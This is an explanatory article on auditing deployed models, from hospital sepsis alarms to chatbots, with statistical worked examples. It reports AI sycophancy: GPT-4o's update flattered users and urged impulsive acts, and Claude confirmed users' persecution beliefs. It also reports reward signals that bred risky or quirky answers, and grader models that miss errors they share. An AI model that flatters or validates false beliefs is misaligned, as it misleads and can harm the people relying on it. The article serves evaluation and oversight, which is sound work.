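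The chart signalled in late 2020. There were several plausible causes: the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and Covid-19 had affected patients' general health. When the researchers kept retraining the model on new patients and monitored it from October 2020, the chart did not signal, and the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59.

This is a realistic demonstration but weak evidence that the method works. There is no independent evidence of whether the original model had become less reliable, and one chart in five would raise an alarm by chance. An AUC of 0.59 is also poor, so the absence of an alarm showed only that the model's risks had not drifted from their earlier pattern.

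### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

The choice of what to monitor also matters. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) simulates a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Doctors see the prediction and decide whether to book a follow-up appointment. The paper compares three kinds of monitoring chart, each with two sources of data: doctors' own decisions, and follow-up appointments assigned partly at random.

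| What the chart checks | If doctors decide | If appointments are randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Whether predictions are correct often enough overall | Needs an initial study of how doctors decide, and assumes the records explain their choices | Needs every kind of patient to have some chance of either option |
| Whether they are correct often enough in each group of patients | Same requirements, plus a target for each group | Same requirement, plus a target for each group |
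| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Assumes the records explain doctors' choices | Needs no assumption about who gets an appointment |

The team introduced a fault after 500 patients and varied its size, which patients it affected and whether they had an appointment. They also ran a naive chart that ignored the effect of the appointments. This chart detected the fault fastest when it affected everyone, partly because the recorded PPV had already fallen when doctors started using the model. In other simulations it was among the slowest.

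Among the six charts that allowed for doctors' actions, those that tested for overly extreme risks were consistently the most likely to detect a fault. Randomisation made little difference to these charts. It helped the other charts detect faults affecting patients with appointments, but slowed their detection of faults affecting patients without appointments, because it left fewer of those patients to observe.

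Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to check for extreme risks using doctors' own decisions. This could help hospitals that can't randomise care, but the simulated doctors met the assumption the method needs. An alarm from this chart is also harder to interpret, since it may come from a small group for whom the model was never accurate.

### Estimating how many cases treatment prevented

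Ansari and colleagues object that these charts can show that a model has changed, but not by how much. They propose estimating the number of cases that the alarm prevented and adding them back:

true PPV = recorded PPV + cases prevented/alerts

In the earlier example, the recorded PPV was 10%. If the 1,000 alerts led to 800 extra treatments, and those treatments reduced the risk of sepsis by an average of 12.5 percentage points, the treatments prevented 100 cases. Counting those cases as correct alerts adds 100/1,000 and brings the PPV back to 20%. In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones even when the recorded PPV was about 65% too low.

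The corrected PPV is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the auditor assumed each treatment reduced the risk by 17.5 percentage points, the corrected PPV would be 24%. Doctors give antibiotics to the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated people can make a useful drug look harmful. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a sepsis alarm that updates its score every 15 minutes.

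### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by randomly withholding some alerts. The computer still records them, but staff care for those patients as if the alarm did not exist. The share of those patients who develop sepsis is then a fair estimate of the PPV, provided the hospital detects sepsis equally well without the alert.

Withholding alerts can harm the patients concerned. The auditor needs about 470 withheld alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in PPV from 20% to 15%, with a 5% chance of reporting a fall when there is none. If treatment prevents half of cases and the model is still working normally, about 47 of those patients would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented. Withholding only a few alerts at a time would not reduce this total. At Michigan's rate of nearly 7,000 flagged hospitalisations in ten and a half months,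 a hospital withholding alerts for 5% of them would need about 14 months to reach 470.

Ansari and colleagues point out that the ethical objection to withholding alerts becomes stronger once an alarm is part of standard care. Staff who rely on it might take the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Yet a hospital that never withholds alerts may keep using a model that has stopped working, which also harms patients.

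The objection is weaker before a hospital adopts its first alarm, because no patient loses a warning they would otherwise have had. The hospital can run the model silently and compare its scores with patients' outcomes. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both Epic models this way, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A silent trial also can't reveal drift that begins after the alarm goes live.

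## AI chatbots: faults spread across millions of ordinary answers

Hospitals eventually record whether a patient developed sepsis, even if the alarm affected the outcome, but chatbot companies usually have no comparable record. Someone who asks about a rash or a quarrel with a friend reads the reply and leaves, and the company never learns whether the advice was good. Chatbots also word their answers differently each time, so one strange reply does not look like a fault. In 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each explained how their checks had missed faults that reached the public.

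### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, which means it tended to please people rather than give them good advice. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they saw that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

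OpenAI did not say what share of conversations the update affected. Since it had finished the rollout, the update presumably affected close to 100% of GPT-4o conversations in ChatGPT for two or three days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

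A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would still have measured users' approval. Approval was the wrong label for good advice, just as cost was the wrong label for illness in the hospital software. Suppose users give a thumbs-up in 60% of their ratings of the old version and 62% of their ratings of the new one. With about 9,300 ratings of each version, the test has an 80% chance of detecting that users prefer the new one, and with a million of each it is practically certain to.

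The same label had probably helped cause the fault. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that OpenAI used to reward the model in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's faults were in the systems that run its models. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that from August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer texts. On August 25, a wrong setting on some chips began to put occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and errors into code. At about the same time, a software change exposed an old bug that sometimes removed the most likely next word from the list Claude chooses from.

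The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, the fault peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so an auditor testing there would have found almost nothing. Anthropic did not report what share of requests the other two faults affected.

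User complaints revealed the problem. They rose sharply on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped isolate the bugs. Engineers fixed the routing on September 4 and finished deploying the fix everywhere by September 18.

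Anthropic's regular tests had missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from freely reading conversations that users had not reported. Each fault had different symptoms, so users described different problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as calling the result "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

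### How an average hides a fault

Suppose 5% of Claude's answers are normally poor, but 15% are poor when they come from the wrong servers. The table shows how many answers an auditor would need to grade in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fault, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Comparison | Poor answers | Answers graded in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, before the fault and with 0.8% misrouted | 5.00% and 5.08% | About 1.2 million |
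| All answers, before the fault and with 16% misrouted | 5.0% and 6.6% | About 3,300 |
| Answers from the right servers and the wrong ones | 5% and 15% | About 140 |

The company knows which server produced each answer, so it could make the last comparison from the first day if someone thought to group answers by server. The true numbers would be somewhat higher because the errors were not independent. After one message went to the wrong server, the next messages in the conversation usually went there too.

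Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, which it plans to run continuously on the systems that serve the public. The company writes the test questions itself, so nobody has to read users' conversations. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was surprised that Anthropic seemed to have no unit tests, which check that a small piece of code gives the right result, and that it planned to rely even more on evaluating answers. His criticism is fair for the word-picking bug, because a program can check directly whether the likeliest word is still on the list. But a unit test might also have missed that bug, which came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

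### Similar incidents in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these complaints to three changes.

| Change | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning before each answer, by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
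| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Some users suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power, which the company denied. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It did not publish the share of users affected.

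The reasoning bug, which appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic staff who use the product. The instruction to write shorter replies had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

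A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the share of programming tasks completed correctly fell from 70% to 67%, an auditor who gave each version different tasks would need about 3,800 per version to detect the drop. Giving both versions the same tasks requires fewer, because hard tasks then count equally against both. If 6% of tasks succeed only without the new instruction and 3% only with it, about 780 tasks are enough.

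OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Staff were checking the model's verbal habits because users had complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" asked them to count the word. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the first clue to its cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 months later. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

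OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy, and that reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

Mentions of goblins in a chatbot's answers do little harm, and a computer can count them by searching for the word. No single word identifies bad advice, so an auditor who wants to measure it needs a person or an AI model to read the conversations.

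### Searching 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to a chatbot. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

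| What the model looked for | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis | About 0.3% | 5,000 |

Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. In some conversations, it used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse a user's belief that relatives, colleagues or the government were secretly persecuting them. If 0.076% of conversations carry a severe risk of distorting beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

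The overall rate also doesn't show the large differences between subjects. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if its advice on relationships stayed the same.

In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. Its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. A company that relies on such scores may be training its chatbot to give riskier answers.

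Risky conversations became more common among the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any particular version of Claude, because a change in who chose to give feedback could also have caused it.

With so many conversations, chance moves the 0.076% by only about 0.004 percentage points in either direction. The grader's errors matter far more. When people rated a set of conversations, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs, but that standard counts a model rating of "severe" as agreeing with a human rating of "moderate". If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 cases would be false. To rule out an error rate that high, people would have to check about 6,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags. The first model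 also loses some real cases, since it kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations rather than all of them.

### Correcting a model's grades with human ones

An auditor can use a modest number of human labels to correct a model's grades. Suppose a model flags 3.0% of a million conversations. People then label a random 2,000 of the million without seeing which ones the model flagged.

| | People flag it | People do not flag it | Total |
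|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 43 | 19 | 62 |
| Grader does not flag it | 1 | 1,937 | 1,938 |
| Total | 44 | 1,956 | 2,000 |

The grader flagged 3.1% of the sample and people flagged 2.2%, so the grader's rate was 0.9 points too high. The auditor subtracts this from the rate for the whole million:

corrected rate = 3.0% + (2.2% − 3.1%) = 2.1%

The auditor could also ignore the grader and report the 2.2%, but that figure is less precise. A random sample may happen to contain too many bad conversations. When it does, the grader usually flags too many of them as well, and the subtraction removes most of the excess. What remains is the variation in the disagreements. If people and the grader disagree about a share d of n conversations, and their rates differ by b, the 95% margin is about

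1.96 × √[(d − b²)/n]

Here the grader and the human labels disagree on 20 of the 2,000 conversations, so d is 1% and b is 0.9%. The margin is ±0.44 points, compared with ±0.64 from the human labels alone. Without the grader, people would have to label about 4,300 conversations to get the smaller margin. Chance variation in the million grades adds almost nothing to the margin.

The benefit depends on the grader's quality. If its labels differed from human labels in about 2.2% of conversations, the margin of error would be no smaller than with human labels alone, however many millions of conversations it had graded. The correction also needs a random sample of the same conversations. Privacy rules make that difficult, because users who let a company read their conversations may differ from those who don't. The human labels also have to measure the right thing. If reviewers reward pleasant answers,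 the correction will make an accurate figure less accurate.

A random sample is little use for very rare faults. At a rate of 0.076%, 2,000 conversations would contain one or two. Reviewers can instead concentrate on the conversations the grader flagged. If they read 500 of the 1,140 flagged as severe and agree with the grader on 300, about 680 of the 1,140 are probably real. Finding cases the grader missed is much harder. The other 1.5 million conversations could contain another 680 or so, and to rule that out people would have to read about 6,600 of those conversations without finding a severe case.

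### When the grader shares the chatbot's mistakes

Companies could avoid some of this labour by having one model check another, but the two may be wrong about the same things. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that more accurate language models share more of their errors, so a better grader is not necessarily a more independent one.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions and gets 100 wrong. A grader answers the same questions and marks the chatbot wrong whenever their answers differ. The grader also gets 100 wrong, including 60 that the chatbot also got wrong. On 36 of those 60 (60%, the average rate that Kim and colleagues found), it chooses the same wrong answer as the chatbot and marks it right, so it catches only 64 of the chatbot's 100 mistakes. It also marks 40 of the chatbot's correct answers as wrong, because it got those questions wrong itself.

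The grader reports 104 mistakes, close to the true 100. An auditor who compared only the totals would conclude that the grader works well, although it missed more than a third of the mistakes.

This may have affected the study of Claude, where one Anthropic model graded conversations that mostly involved another. The grader will not flag a false claim that both models would rate as plausible. The size of this effect is unknown. Related models do not share every mistake. When Anthropic asked two versions of Claude to review the code behind the reasoning bug, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

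Human labels correct the overall error rate even if the grader shares the chatbot's mistakes, provided the human labelers don't share them too. But the auditor has to collect new labels when the chatbot changes. Otherwise, a new version could make more of the mistakes that the grader misses, and the corrected rate would not rise.

### Testing by betting

Human labels are expensive, so developers often test a chatbot on only 10 to 50 cases. They look for weak spots, choose each new case based on the last result, and stop when they think they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests are not valid when testing is done this way. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that is, in which the auditor bets against the chatbot.

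Suppose a company says its chatbot answers at least 95% of questions correctly, and an auditor suspects the figure is 85% for some group of questions. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and stakes all of it on each answer. A wrong answer is three times as likely if the auditor is right (15% instead of 5%), so it multiplies the money by 3. A correct answer multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89.

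| Next results | Money afterwards |
|---|---|
| 3 successes | 0.72 |
| 1 failure | 2.15 |
| 2 successes | 1.72 |
| 1 failure | 5.16 |
| 3 successes | 3.70 |
| 1 failure | 11.09 |
| 2 successes | 8.88 |
| 1 failure | 26.63 |

After four failures and ten successes, the auditor has about 27 units. This exceeds 20 (1/0.05), the threshold for a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the auditor can reject the company's claim after 14 cases.

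The limit works because the bet is fair. If the chatbot succeeds exactly 95% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.85/0.95, which equals 1, so the auditor's average wealth stays at 1 whenever the auditor stops. If P is the chance of ever reaching 20, the runs that reach 20 contribute at least 20P to that average, so P is at most 5%. Statisticians call this kind of running total an e-process.

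The multipliers are the likelihood ratios of Wald's sequential test, but here the auditor can also choose each question after seeing the earlier results. If every group of questions meets the 95% standard, the bets are not profitable on average, no matter how the auditor chooses among the groups.

A badly chosen bet can still miss a real fault. The auditor in the example needs about 50 cases on average if the true success rate is 85%, and about ten if it is 60%. But if the rate is 92%, the auditor's money tends to shrink, even though the chatbot falls short of the standard. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test a version that estimates the failure rate from earlier answers and adjusts the next bet. Another version divides the starting money among bets that begin at different times, so that an auditor who needs 30 cases to find a weak spot has not lost most of the money by then.

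### Failing an audit and passing one

A chatbot fails the audit if the evidence shows that it falls below the standard in some group that makes up at least a set share of cases, such as 5%. Passing is harder to define, because an auditor who finds no such group may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues give the auditor a set number of cases, such as 40, in which to find a weak spot. The auditor then starts a second bet, this time that the chatbot does better than the standard on the cases chosen. They prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass any earlier, since the auditor might still find the weak spot on the next case.

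Passing can also take many cases. If the standard is 95% and the auditor bets on 99%, each success multiplies the money by only about 1.04, so it takes 73 successes in a row to reach 20 times the starting amount.

The researchers first tried their method on 448 difficult science questions, with made-up results in which a model did badly in chemistry. The standard was 85%, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. The best version, which combined adjustable bets with different starting times, found the weak spot more often than audits with sampling plans fixed in advance, many of which passed the faulty model. An auditor who already knew where the problem was could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. When the model had no weak spot, no version of the test reported one.

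The second experiment used a real system that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing. People had checked its work on 81 notes in 28 categories, or 2,268 results. Its results matched theirs 88% of the time, above the researchers' 83% standard, but 11 categories fell below that standard. The worst, which identified high-priority patients, reached 58%. The auditing program had no category labels, but it learned from the text to choose more cases from the weak categories. The same version of the test again did best, apart from an auditor given some of the weak categories beforehand.

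These results support the method, but both experiments used computer programs as auditors, and the researchers have not yet tested it with people choosing the cases. The method also cannot estimate how often a chatbot fails in normal use, because the auditor deliberately picks difficult cases. If the auditor writes the questions instead of drawing them from real use, the weak spot may be much rarer among real users than assumed in the test. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), by some of the same researchers, uses betting to look for changes in data that keep arriving.

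A pass means only that this auditor did not find a weak spot. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass approaches a guarantee for every large group if the auditor has a big enough budget and a strategy that is certain to find any weak spot eventually. They warn against claiming such a guarantee after a weak audit.

The 5% limit on false alarms also depends on the grader marking each answer correctly. Suppose a chatbot meets the 95% standard exactly, but the grader marks 5% of its good answers as failures. The recorded success rate is then about 90%, and the auditor's money grows by an average of 10% per case. If the auditor keeps testing, the chatbot will eventually fail even though it met the standard.
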